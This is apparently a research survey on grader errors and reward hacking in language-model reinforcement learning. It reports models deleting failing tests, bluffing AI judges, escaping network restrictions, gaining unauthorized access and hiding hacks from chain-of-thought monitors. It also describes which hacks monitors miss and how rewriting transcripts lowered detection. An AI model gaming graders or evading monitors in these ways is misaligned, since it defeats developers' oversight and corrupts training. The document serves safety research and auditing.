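A later pass over the rest of SWE-smith found another 264 wrong fixes, bringing the total to 324, or 6.5% of the 5,016 trajectories. This is close to the 6.9% from the original sample, even though the later pass used a stricter review and a cheaper model to write the scripts. Some of these trajectories had ended before the agent submitted anything, so Rajan rebuilt their patches from the edits.

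Each of these figures is the share of rewarded trajectories that should not have been rewarded. They don't measure how often tests rejected good patches, because the collections' developers had already removed the trajectories that failed. The developers used the remaining trajectories for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate recorded examples. In reinforcement learning, the share of wrong rewards could rise or fall as the policy changes. Rajan sampled one trajectory per task in SWE-smith, R2E-Gym and Open-SWE-Traces, so a task with one rewarded attempt counts as much as a task with fifty.

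### Two hacks in one OpenAI run

The best-known public account of wrong rewards in a frontier run, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), is now well over a year old. It describes the training of a model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini. *CoT Monitoring*, the accompanying paper, describes the model as OpenAI's most advanced at the time. On the coding tasks, the model received partly finished software and instructions to make all the tests pass.

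During training, GPT-4o served as a monitor, reading the policy's episodes and flagging suspicious ones. The policy found two hacks that worked in nearly all training environments. OpenAI's staff noticed each hack and patched the bugs behind it by hand, and the hacking rate then fell steeply.

A hack that works on nearly every task usually exploits a flaw in the system that runs the tests, like the shared flaws auditors have found in benchmarks. Such a hack can make the grader's error rate jump within a run, and one repair can bring it back down. An audit of episodes from before the jump would miss the problem, and an average over the whole run would understate the peak error rate.

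OpenAI compared a monitor that read only the policy's actions with one that also read its chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. The second monitor caught many hacks that the first missed, and missed almost none that the first caught. The chain of thought often contained explicit plans to hack, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

OpenAI then penalized the policy whenever its reasoning triggered a monitor. The policy cheated less often, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. The monitor read only the reasoning in this experiment, so one that also read the actions might have done better. Still, once flags affect the reward, a falling flag rate could mean either that the policy is cheating less or that it is hiding its cheating better.

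### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic reports on its models in system cards, which describe how it trained and tested them. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, gives shares of training episodes for particular behaviours:

| Behaviour in training | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Trying to get around network restrictions to reach the internet and shortcut a task | About 0.05% |
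| Succeeding | About 0.01% |
| Gaining more access than the task allowed, such as reaching a command line from a restricted interface | About 0.2% |

*Reward Hacking*, which draws on the same summary, notes that the review covered several hundred thousand training transcripts. If the rates come from that sample, 0.01% is a few dozen episodes. The review also found the model deleting failing tests, making up input data and quietly changing the problem it was given.

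Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the same model reports that the company checks environments before training for possible reward hacks and for mismatches between the prompt and the reward. The check found numerous problems, which Anthropic fixed, but the company knows that it trained on some faulty environments before catching them. Anthropic has not measured how effective the check is.

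During training, monitors read the episodes. To test them, Anthropic ran a key component of its monitoring system on a set of realistic reward hacks. It detected about 90% of the hacks often enough that Anthropic would have rated each a severe issue if it had appeared in training. The hacks it missed or caught unreliably are revealing:

- The model did only the part of the task that the grader would check, or looked for tasks that offered "free points".
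- It stated a wrong answer so confidently that an AI judge accepted it.
- It tried to use a tool in an unsupported way, which the monitor put down to inefficiency.
- It used a hack that its instructions described as permissible. Anthropic sometimes adds such instructions, called inoculation prompts, so that a model that learns a hack is less likely to learn broader misbehaviour from it.

Anthropic also asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught, to make them harder to detect. With a single attempt per hack, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every hack still counted as a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks dropped below the threshold for a severe issue. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

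In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. The company evidently knows of such environments in its training, but it didn't say in this statement how many there were or how many rewards they affected.

### Rewards that depended on private reasoning

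OpenAI and Anthropic have both discovered that they accidentally let some of their graders read the policy's chain of thought. Both companies try to avoid this because a policy that loses reward for what it writes in its reasoning may learn to leave things out, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

If the designers want the reward to depend only on the work, a reward that changes with the reasoning is an error. Suppose a model produces the same correct spreadsheet twice, but in one attempt its reasoning includes "I'm not sure about the total in row 12". An AI judge that sees this remark might give that attempt a lower score. At least one reward must then be wrong, because the spreadsheets are identical. Such errors are systematic, and the policy can learn to avoid whatever triggers them.

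At Anthropic, a technical error gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos Preview. The affected tasks were office work, computer use through a graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases, this code included reward models.

The error had also gone unnoticed in the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a separate error that exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of the older Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this.

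OpenAI found its own cases of accidental chain-of-thought grading after it built a system to detect them and ran it on past training runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories for one of the models, GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI had already finished training on those rewards when it ran the scan.

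These percentages count episodes in which a grader could see the reasoning. The share of wrong rewards could be far lower, because a program that only compares a number with the answer key would return the same reward whether or not it could see the reasoning. OpenAI therefore tested how much access to the reasoning changed the grader's verdicts. A grader with access and one without it agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly.

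Redwood points out that this test can't detect small effects. If changing the prompt alters 3% of verdicts, an additional 1% from access to the reasoning could easily go unnoticed. One percent of the 1.5% of trajectories is only about one in 6,700 of all trajectories in the run, but those would contain 1.5 billion tokens if the run used ten trillion, as Redwood guesses.

OpenAI also measured how well monitors could follow the models' reasoning and found little change over the affected stages of training. It repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and got a similar score. Redwood concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. It still saw perhaps a 3% chance that the models had learned not to mention misaligned goals or other worrying things in their reasoning. A general score might not reveal this if such remarks were already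 very rare.

### Checking what the grader receives

Re-grading the finished work would probably not have revealed these errors. If seeing the policy's reasoning changes one verdict in a hundred, those changes are hard to tell apart from the grader's ordinary mistakes. Inspecting the grader's input is much easier, because an engineer can see whether it contains the reasoning without knowing the right answer to the task.

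Redwood suggests that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught Anthropic's 8% error. The probability of seeing at least one affected input is $1-(1-q)^{100}$, where *q* is the affected share:

| Share of episodes affected | Chance of seeing at least one in 100 |
|---|---|
| 8% (Anthropic, three models) | 99.98% |
| 1.5% (OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% |
| 0.01% (upper limit for Anthropic's earlier error) | 1% |

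The engineer also has to know that the reasoning shouldn't be there, and Redwood suspects that miscommunication at Anthropic contributed to the problem. Anthropic would need to check about 30,000 random inputs to have a 95% chance of catching an error that affects 0.01% of episodes. Because that error was concentrated near the end of training, sampling the final stage more heavily would have made sense.

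An automated check can also change only the reasoning in a trajectory and send it to the grader again. If the reward changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the grader is using the reasoning. Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error should have taken a few person-hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments before training would take a couple of person-weeks.

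### Flagged episodes, wrong rewards and cheating rates

Shares of flagged episodes, such as 0.2%, are not directly comparable with the 6.9% of wrong fixes in SWE-smith. A monitor for cheating is designed to flag suspicious behaviour, not an agent that honestly tried to fix a bug, got it wrong and passed a weak test. It may also flag an episode that earned no reward. At the rates in the Mythos Preview card, for example, only about one in five attempts to get around the network restrictions succeeded.

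The following example shows how much a flag rate can understate the number of wrong rewards. The numbers are invented, although the pattern of missed cases follows Anthropic's test. Suppose a grader rewards 100,000 episodes, of which 3,000 are wrong:

| Kind of rewarded episode | Episodes | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious cheating | 500 | 90% | 450 |
| Doing only the graded part, or bluffing the judge | 500 | 20% | 100 |
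| Honest mistakes that the grader accepts | 2,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Correct work | 97,000 | 0.1% | 97 |

The monitor flags 647 episodes, or 0.65%, but 3% of the rewards are wrong. The Rogan-Gladen formula can correct for the monitor's mistakes if it uses the monitor's sensitivity to all wrong rewards, which is 550 out of 3,000, or 18%. With that figure, the formula gives 3%. With the 90% sensitivity measured on obvious cheating, it gives 0.61%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 0.65%.

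Another reason Anthropic's figure of about 90% can't replace this sensitivity is that it is the share of tested hacks that the monitor caught often enough to raise a serious alarm. If a hack appears in 10,000 episodes, flagging a fraction of them may be enough to alert the staff, but estimating an error rate requires the share of hacked episodes that the monitor catches.

Repairs can make the bias worse over time. Suppose two hacks each earn 1,000 wrong rewards, and the monitor flags 90% of episodes with the first and 10% of episodes with the second. Developers notice the first hack and fix it. If nothing else changes, flags fall by 90%, from 1,000 to 100, but wrong rewards fall by only half. Redwood has criticized Anthropic on related grounds, arguing that selecting against the hacking developers can see may push a model towards hacking they can't see.

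False alarms can also make a flag rate too high, and the rate depends on whether it is calculated over all episodes or only rewarded ones. If 0.2% of all episodes are flagged, all of the flagged episodes earned a reward, and the grader rewards 40% of episodes, then 0.5% of rewarded episodes are flagged.

Cheating rates from special tests are often much higher than either of these figures. *Reward Hacking* reports that Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. All earlier Claude models had higher rates. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, reported rates from 0.8% to 62.8% in a test designed to reveal cheating.

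A test made of impossible problems measures what a model tends to do when it can't succeed honestly, but most training tasks have an honest solution. Suppose 2% of the tasks in a training run are impossible, and the policy cheats on 37.5% of its attempts at those and never on anything else. Cheating would then occur in 0.75% of episodes. If only 0.2% of the tasks were impossible, it would occur in 0.075%. To turn the test result into an error rate for training, a lab would need to know how often the policy faces tasks it can't pass honestly, and how often the graders reward the cheating.

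### The missing production figures

None of these disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic gives the share of rewarded episodes in a production run that were wrong, or the share of correct responses that earned no reward. They also don't break down grading errors by type of task, although answer checkers, test suites and AI judges fail in different ways. Anthropic's test of its monitor gives no per-episode sensitivity for real training data and no false alarm rate, so outsiders can't convert the monitor's flag rates into error rates.

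Cost doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle to measuring the wrongly rewarded share for coding tasks with a reference solution. Rajan spent $45.88 on AI model fees to run the scripts for the SWE-smith audit, or about five cents per patch. A lab could run the same comparison on thousands of rewarded episodes and pay engineers to review the patches that differ, along with a random sample of those that don't. Office work and open-ended research are harder to audit this way because they often have no reference solution to run.

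## Why accuracy on typical samples does not show what training will select

If a lab re-grades a random sample of its policy's responses, it learns how often the grader is wrong about what the policy writes now. Training then moves the policy towards whatever responses the grader rewards, including those it rewards by mistake. An error that almost no response triggers at the start of a run can therefore produce most of the rewards by the end.

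### The argument in numbers

The argument has four steps:

1. Training compares the rewards that different behaviours earn and makes the better-rewarded ones more common.
2. A repeatable false positive raises the average reward of one particular behaviour.
3. If that behaviour now earns more than honest work does, it becomes more common with each update.
4. This growth compounds, so a behaviour that starts out rare takes longer to spread but can still take over.

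Suppose honest attempts at a set of tasks succeed 60% of the time, and the grader judges all of them correctly. There is also an exploit, such as a phrase that makes an AI judge accept anything. Responses that use it always earn the reward and never complete the task. The untrained policy uses the exploit in 1 response out of 10,000, so the grader starts out 99.99% accurate.

Now suppose that each training step multiplies a behaviour's weight by $e^r$, where *r* is its average reward. The exploit's weight grows by a factor of 2.72 per step and the weight of honest work by 1.82, so the ratio between them grows by a factor of 1.49. The exploit reaches half of all responses after

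$$t = \frac{\ln 9{,}999}{1 - 0.6} \approx 23 \text{ steps}$$

| Step | Responses using the exploit | Responses rewarded | Responses correct | Grader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 60.2% | 59.7% | 99.5% |
| 15 | 3.9% | 61.6% | 57.7% | 96.1% |
| 20 | 23% | 69.2% | 46.2% | 77% |
| 23 | 50% | 79.9% | 30.2% | 50% |
| 30 | 94% | 97.7% | 3.5% | 6% |

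Almost nothing seems to happen for the first ten training steps. An auditor who re-graded 1,000 random responses before training would have a 90% chance of not seeing the exploit.

If the exploit were 100 times rarer, it would still reach half of all responses by about step 35, instead of step 23. The difference in reward between the exploit and honest work has a much larger effect. If honest work succeeded 95% of the time instead of 60%, the exploit would take 184 steps to reach half.

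A grader that makes far more mistakes can be safer. Suppose another grader accepts every correct response and a random 10% of incorrect ones. It errs on 4% of honest attempts, so it is 96% accurate at the start of training. The exploit gets an average reward of 0.1 and honest work gets 0.64, so training selects against the exploit. The errors slow learning a little, because the grader's Youden's J of 0.9 makes the learning signal a tenth weaker than a perfect grader's.

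### What the example leaves out

The growth rule simplifies real algorithms, which take steps of different sizes, limit how far one update can move the policy, and sometimes penalize the policy for moving away from the starting model. One step in the example therefore does not correspond to one GRPO update, and the figure of 23 is not a forecast for real training.

In the calculation, the exploit also grows even if the policy never produces it. With 256 responses per step, the policy would write 5,888 responses in 23 steps, and at the exploit's starting rate there is a 55% chance that none of them would contain it. Producing it a few times may not be enough for the policy to learn it either. In the film quotation experiment described earlier, a small model never learned a rewarded behaviour that it started out producing about 0.5% of the time. The outcome can also depend on chance. Gupta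 and Joshi describe ten training runs against the same AI judge that differed only in their random seeds. Five of them collapsed, mostly onto empty responses that the judge accepted.

The example assumes that honest work stays at 60%, but in a successful run honest work improves, which shrinks the exploit's advantage. The example also assumes that the exploit works on every task, whereas many real loopholes exist on only one.

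### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues tested how different kinds of error affect training, using the deliberately damaged arithmetic checkers described earlier. A typical question was 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with new questions at every step, and tracked the true reward alongside the one used in training. Both models initially answered about 20% of questions correctly.

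This table gives the share of new questions that each model answered correctly on a single try after training:

| Checker used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rewards 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
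| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, although OLMo still finished 13.5 points behind when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. A checker that rejected everything in English also only delayed learning, even though its false negative rate started close to 100%. Qwen got around it by switching to Chinese, and OLMo by repeating certain English words that fooled the language detector.

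When the checker systematically accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every response then earned the reward, so GRPO had almost no differences in reward to learn from. Accuracy stopped improving, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau.

The two trigger words led to different results because the models behaved differently when they used them. In the "Certainly" runs, the models opened with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. In the "python" runs, they wrote something that looked like Python code and made up its output, so training reinforced a bad way of doing arithmetic and the true reward collapsed. A run can collapse even if the checker's false positive rate is very low at the start.

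To predict which triggers do this, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain trigger *t*, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage response *y* would get from a perfect checker. A positive value means responses with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group, and a negative value means worse.

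They then ran 51 more experiments with OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The untrained model used each phrase in 5% to 15% of its responses. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
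| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Phrases associated with good answers led to plateaus whether they were common or rare. Common phrases associated with bad answers caused a collapse. For example, the model learned to repeat its prompt, which contained the words "reason step by". Rarer phrases associated with bad answers faded, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker.

This last result contradicts the simple example. By that example's arithmetic, a phrase that always earns the reward and appears in 5.9% of responses should overtake honest work with a 20% success rate within four steps, but "let me verify" disappeared. This is probably because the phrase was competing with the best honest ways of answering, which can succeed far more often than the 20% average. Some ways of doing these sums are right about 90% of the time. Once the policy mostly uses them, an exploit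 earns only about 0.1 more reward on average, and whichever behaviour is already more common tends to stay ahead.

Experiments with unreliable triggers fit this explanation. When "python" earned the reward for a wrong answer only half the time, the models didn't exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect checker. When it worked 80% of the time, learning was much slower, and Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but recovered after about step 100.

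If exploits of the reward are rare at first, that therefore gives some protection on tasks the policy quickly learns to do well. It should protect less on hard tasks, where honest work is seldom rewarded. Gupta and Joshi describe a study where a policy could overwrite the program that evaluated it. The policy's first attempts failed and it stopped trying for a while, but it later succeeded, most readily when rewards for honest work were scarce.

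None of the 51 phrases was nearly as rare as 1 in 10,000, so these experiments do not test the long quiet period in the example. An exploit has no effect if the policy never tries it. The instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training and learned as if the checker had no errors.

A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer did more damage, especially to OLMo, than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it accepted fewer wrong answers at first. This was probably because it pushed the model towards guesses that were consistently too high or too low.

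When a perfect checker was used for one step in ten, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required a perfect checker on every second step, and even then, in most cases, the models kept using the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

### Error rates that move with the policy

Real graders can also make errors more often as a policy improves. The grader without reference answers mentioned earlier accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong responses and 83% of a strong model's. This comparison was between different models and involved no reinforcement learning, so it only suggests what might happen to one policy during training.

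A higher false positive rate doesn't necessarily mean more wrong rewards, because a stronger model gives fewer wrong answers. Suppose this grader accepts every correct response. If the weak model is right 40% of the time and the strong one 80%, the share of rewarded responses that are wrong falls from 32% to 17%. But developers often replace tasks that have become too easy. If the strong model gets harder tasks and is right only 40% of the time, that share rises to 55%.

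The grader also had a much higher false negative rate on harder problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, it rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Moving to harder tasks could therefore make both kinds of error more common.

Two other studies in the survey tracked errors within a training run. One was the medical study mentioned earlier, in which wrongly credited criteria increased with a weak AI judge. When the policy's responses newly earned credit for a criterion during training, that credit was wrong 39% of the time at first and 65% later, so most of the apparent progress on the rubric was no longer real.

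In the other, the grader treated the policy's most common answer in each group as correct. The share of accurate rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. Once most answers in a group are the same wrong answer, this method rewards that answer and makes it more common.

### Training that tolerates errors

Some experiments have found that training still works well when the grader makes mistakes. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. The reward was the fraction of tests that a program passed. In their main experiment, they inverted every test result in randomly chosen groups of responses.

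With perfect grading, the model's average score on 90 other problems was 89.0%. Inverting up to 20% of groups changed the score by less than one percentage point, and inverting 30% lowered it by 2.0 points. The losses became large at 40%. These estimates are imprecise; at 20%, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse than perfect grading to 1.8 points better.

The mathematics explains much of this tolerance. Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is

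$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

so with 20% of groups inverted, training keeps 60% of its signal on average and still moves in the right direction. The errors also change each time a prompt comes up, so no behaviour can rely on them.

Inverting the rewards for individual responses seemed to hurt more than inverting them for whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the model's best score was 86.4% with individual inversions, compared with 89.1% with group inversions and 90.0% with perfect grading, although only two runs used individual inversions. Some models also tolerate more errors than others. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions inverted, compared with 75.9% without errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

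Plesner and colleagues point out that their artificial errors don't include persistent blind spots. They also trained with AI judges that predicted whether each test would pass, so the errors could depend on what the policy wrote. The policy's best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the true score then fell while the judge's rewards rose. Both results come from single runs, but the second looks much more like the policy exploiting the judge than like random noise.

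### A test with naturally weak code tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* is stronger evidence that errors can be harmless, because it used systematic errors already present in a real test suite, MBPP's original tests. The study trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks with these tests, and again with a larger set of about 105 generated tests per task. It did five runs of 400 steps with each set and kept everything else the same. It fixed its main questions and its standard for a harmful effect before the data existed.

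The models trained with the weak tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward. On tasks outside the training set, they scored only 0.20 points lower than the models trained with the stronger tests, and the study ruled out a loss of more than about 0.75 points. Throughout training, about 15% of the responses that the weak tests rewarded failed the stronger ones. An audit confirmed that nearly half of these responses were wrong. Many of the others failed because of problems with the stronger tests, such as invalid inputs.

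The wrongly rewarded share did not grow. A follow-up with two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, ran for 800 steps and found no growth either, although the Llama result was too imprecise to rule out a slow increase.

In this study, typical samples predicted false positives during training fairly well. The study drew 16 responses per task from the model before training and measured the share that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. That share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded responses that were false positives during training. The wrong programs that training rewarded were mostly ones the model already wrote.

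A wrong program that passes the tests gets the same reward as a correct one. If a group contains both, their advantages are equal, so training does not favour the wrong one. In about 12% of groups with a passing response, every passing response was a false positive, so training did favour wrong programs there. But a wrong program that passes the tests for one task is usually no help on another. Even on the task that produced the most lasting false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model was not repeating a single trick.

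The Qwen models trained with weak tests did 1.60 points worse on tasks outside the training set whose original tests were also weak. This is some sign of harm, but the study treats the result as exploratory, and the deepseek models showed the opposite pattern.

These were small models writing short programs. A more capable policy might learn to exploit a flaw that many weak tests share, such as checking only the examples in the task description, wherever it appears. The two hacks in the OpenAI run described earlier worked in nearly all environments, and training can spread this kind of error most easily.

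### Why the results differ

An error changes what training selects if it gives some behaviour more reward than the honest alternatives. Random inversions affect all behaviours alike. The weak MBPP tests consistently reward certain wrong programs more than others, but not more than correct ones, and each of those programs passes on only one task. The word "python" received full reward on every question when honest answers were receiving about 0.2. The experiments that found training tolerates a 20% error rate are therefore consistent with those that found a rare error can ruin it.

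Systematic errors that the policy can't exploit still harm training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that replaced reference answers with a model's own wrong answers. The model couldn't apply these wrong answers to other questions, but it still learned from them. Replacing 10% of the reference answers lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8 points.

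*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of error on a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. A model receives a request to use a tool, along with the rules that allow or block it, and explains the decision by naming which of the request's ten features mattered. These features include the user's role and the target of the request.

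One faulty grader checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. Naming almost every feature satisfies this check, and in two runs the model went from naming five or six features to naming about eight. In the first run, the average score from the grader reached 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the exact reward raised the true score to 0.87 on average.

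Another grader used an outdated set of rules with one rule missing. Its scores were far too low, but it still ranked explanations in nearly the right order. Because training compares responses within a group, the low scores did no clear harm, and the model finished with a true score of 0.84 to 0.88.

Random noise did considerable damage in this study. When the grader misread each feature 15% of the time, it made at least one mistake on about 80% of explanations, and the true score ended at 0.65 to 0.68, about as low as with the exploited grader. Exploitation also did less harm in later runs. The grader that rewarded padding lowered the true score by 0.22 in the original experiments, but by only 0.02 to 0.10 in ten runs with other software and settings. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference, including the precision of the model's weights, but none accounted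 for it. Their results are better evidence for distinguishing between kinds of error than for any formula for the damage.

### From behaviours to motivations

The behavioural selection model extends this reasoning to motivations. A motivation here is whatever leads an AI model to choose actions it expects to produce a particular result. Training tends to strengthen a motivation if the resulting actions earn more reward than those another motivation would have produced. The important quantity is therefore the difference in reward between motivations across the whole of training.

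Suppose one motivation is to do every task honestly, and another is to take whichever route gets the most reward. They lead to the same behaviour on 99% of tasks. On the other 1%, an exploit always works, while honest attempts succeed 60% of the time. The second motivation therefore gets 0.004 more reward per task on average (0.01 × 0.4). Under the growth rule used above, if it starts with a weight of 1 in 10,000, it would need about 2,300 steps to reach a weight of one half, instead of 23. Repairing half of the faulty tasks would double that time, so lowering the error rate reduces the selection pressure toward exploits even if a few remain.

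The wrong rewards don't determine which motivation replaces the intended one. A model might be training-gaming, either for the reward itself or for some later aim, or it might have a separate habit for each kind of faulty test. All these models could behave identically in training and earn the same rewards. Which of them develops would then depend on factors such as what the model learned in pretraining, which motivations are easiest to learn, and which behaviours it happened to try early on. Developers also test models before release and may reject those that cheat visibly, which adds another kind of selection.

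Reward hacking doesn't show that a model aims at reward, because reward can strengthen a habit such as hard-coding a test's answer without the model ever reasoning about reward. But language models are trained on text about reinforcement learning before they undergo it, so some may reason about reward early enough for training to reinforce that reasoning.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure directly whether a model's beliefs about its grader affect what it does. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented articles and papers. One set implied that graders reward a certain coding style while the model's developers prefer another, and the other set implied the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style its supposed grader rewards, those beliefs are affecting its behavior.

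They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often, while their response to other authorities changed much less. Their honesty also depended more on the grader. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a tool that it needed to finish a task. The late version's decision to keep or break its promise depended much more on what it believed graders reward than the early version's did.

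Training gpt-oss-120b, an open model, on reward hacks raised the difference between the two copies from 33 to 86 percentage points. The difference rose much less in another model, Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues stress that reward hacking and aiming at reward can occur separately, since a model can skip difficult tests out of habit, and a model that aims at reward can behave well when good behaviour earns it. They did not measure how often the graders in the o3 run were wrong, so their results can't show whether wrong rewards caused the change.

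## Finding rare errors that training could amplify

In the last section's example, an exploit in one response out of 10,000 took over a training run within 23 steps. A lab would like to find such an exploit while it is still rare, but random re-grading is a slow way to do it. If a fraction *q* of rewarded episodes is wrong and the auditor never misses an error, the chance of finding none in *n* independent audits is $(1-q)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *q* gives the rule of three mentioned earlier:

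$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 audits find no errors, we can rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence takes about 30,000 such audits.

Rajan spent five cents per patch on comparing patches with reference solutions, so 30,000 automated comparisons at that rate would cost about $1,500. But the professionals who graded the GDPval benchmark needed over an hour per comparison, and at that pace 30,000 audits would take one person about 15 years. An auditor who misses half of the errors needs twice as many audits. Auditing several responses to the same prompt also provides less information than auditing the same number of responses to different prompts, because errors cluster within prompts.

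### Auditing suspicious episodes

Suppose 100 of a million rewarded episodes share an exploit. Auditing 1,000 episodes at random has about a 10% chance of finding at least one of them. If a filter first flags 5,000 suspicious episodes, including 90 of the 100 with the exploit, auditing 200 of the flagged episodes at random has about a 97% chance.

The filter can be a simple search for edits to test files or an AI judge. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing faulty systems, uses GPT-6 Astra to give each trajectory a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Scores of 0.3 and above cover broadly undesirable behaviour, such as looking for solution files. At 0.85 and above, the agent typically had a strategy for passing the checks without doing the intended repair. A high-scoring trajectory counts as a successful exploit, and so matters for measuring wrong rewards, only if it also earned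 the reward. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found an AI judge highly effective at detecting unambiguous hacks in programming tasks, and adding hidden tests improved detection very little.

The lab has very probably found the exploit it was looking for, but it still knows little about errors that the filter doesn't recognise. Ten of the 100 exploits are still among the other 995,000 episodes, and thousands of those episodes could contain a different exploit that looks like ordinary work. If the lab also audits 800 of them and finds nothing wrong, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.375%, or about 3,700 wrong rewards.

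The pile's error rate is also misleading. In the example, it is 1.8%, which is 180 times the true rate of 0.01%. Weighting corrects this, as in the sampling audit described earlier. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that the weighted estimate is valid however poor the filter is, provided the auditor samples at random both inside and outside the pile.

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) shows how much weighting can matter. A panel of AI models checked 3,000 of 46,479 items translated from Pali, an ancient Indian language, using a sample that deliberately overrepresented risky items. The panel found major errors in 6.9% of the sample, but the weighted estimate for the whole collection was 2.9%. The 500 riskiest items had a major-error rate of 28% but contained only about a tenth of the collection's estimated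 major errors.

### Fuzzing the grader

Auditors can also look for errors before training starts, without waiting for the policy to produce them. Fuzzing means giving a program many generated inputs to see which ones it handles wrongly. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied it to graders in four steps:

1. Take a task with a known answer.
2. Generate wrong responses by rule, such as a response with two contradictory answers, or a program that prints the expected output without computing it.
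3. Run each response through the grader and through a stricter one.
4. Inspect every response that the first grader accepts and the stricter one rejects.

Ray's deliberately faulty graders accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong requests to use a tool and 56% of wrong programs. Ray planted the faults and chose the wrong responses, so these figures show that fuzzing can expose such faults but don't measure how often real graders err. Fuzzing also helps with repairing graders. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the share of wrong mathematics answers accepted from 83% to 23%, and comparing numbers more strictly cut it to zero.

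Ray then fuzzed existing software. Math-Verify, the answer checker described earlier, accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All ten mentioned the right number in a sentence without marking it as the final answer, so accepting them was an error only if the designers require that format. A tool for checking structured data accepted none of 80 wrong requests, but it had failed to read any of them, so the result doesn't show whether it would reject a readable request with the wrong contents.

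Finding no errors doesn't mean none exist, and the rule of three can't provide an upper limit on the error rate here because generated responses aren't a random sample of what the policy writes. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained an AI judge to reject meaningless tokens it had previously accepted. Average false positives per training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the runs collapsed. But a fresh search still found tokens that the improved judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. In another example they describe, a reward model withstood a direct search for weaknesses, but a policy learned to exploit it during training.

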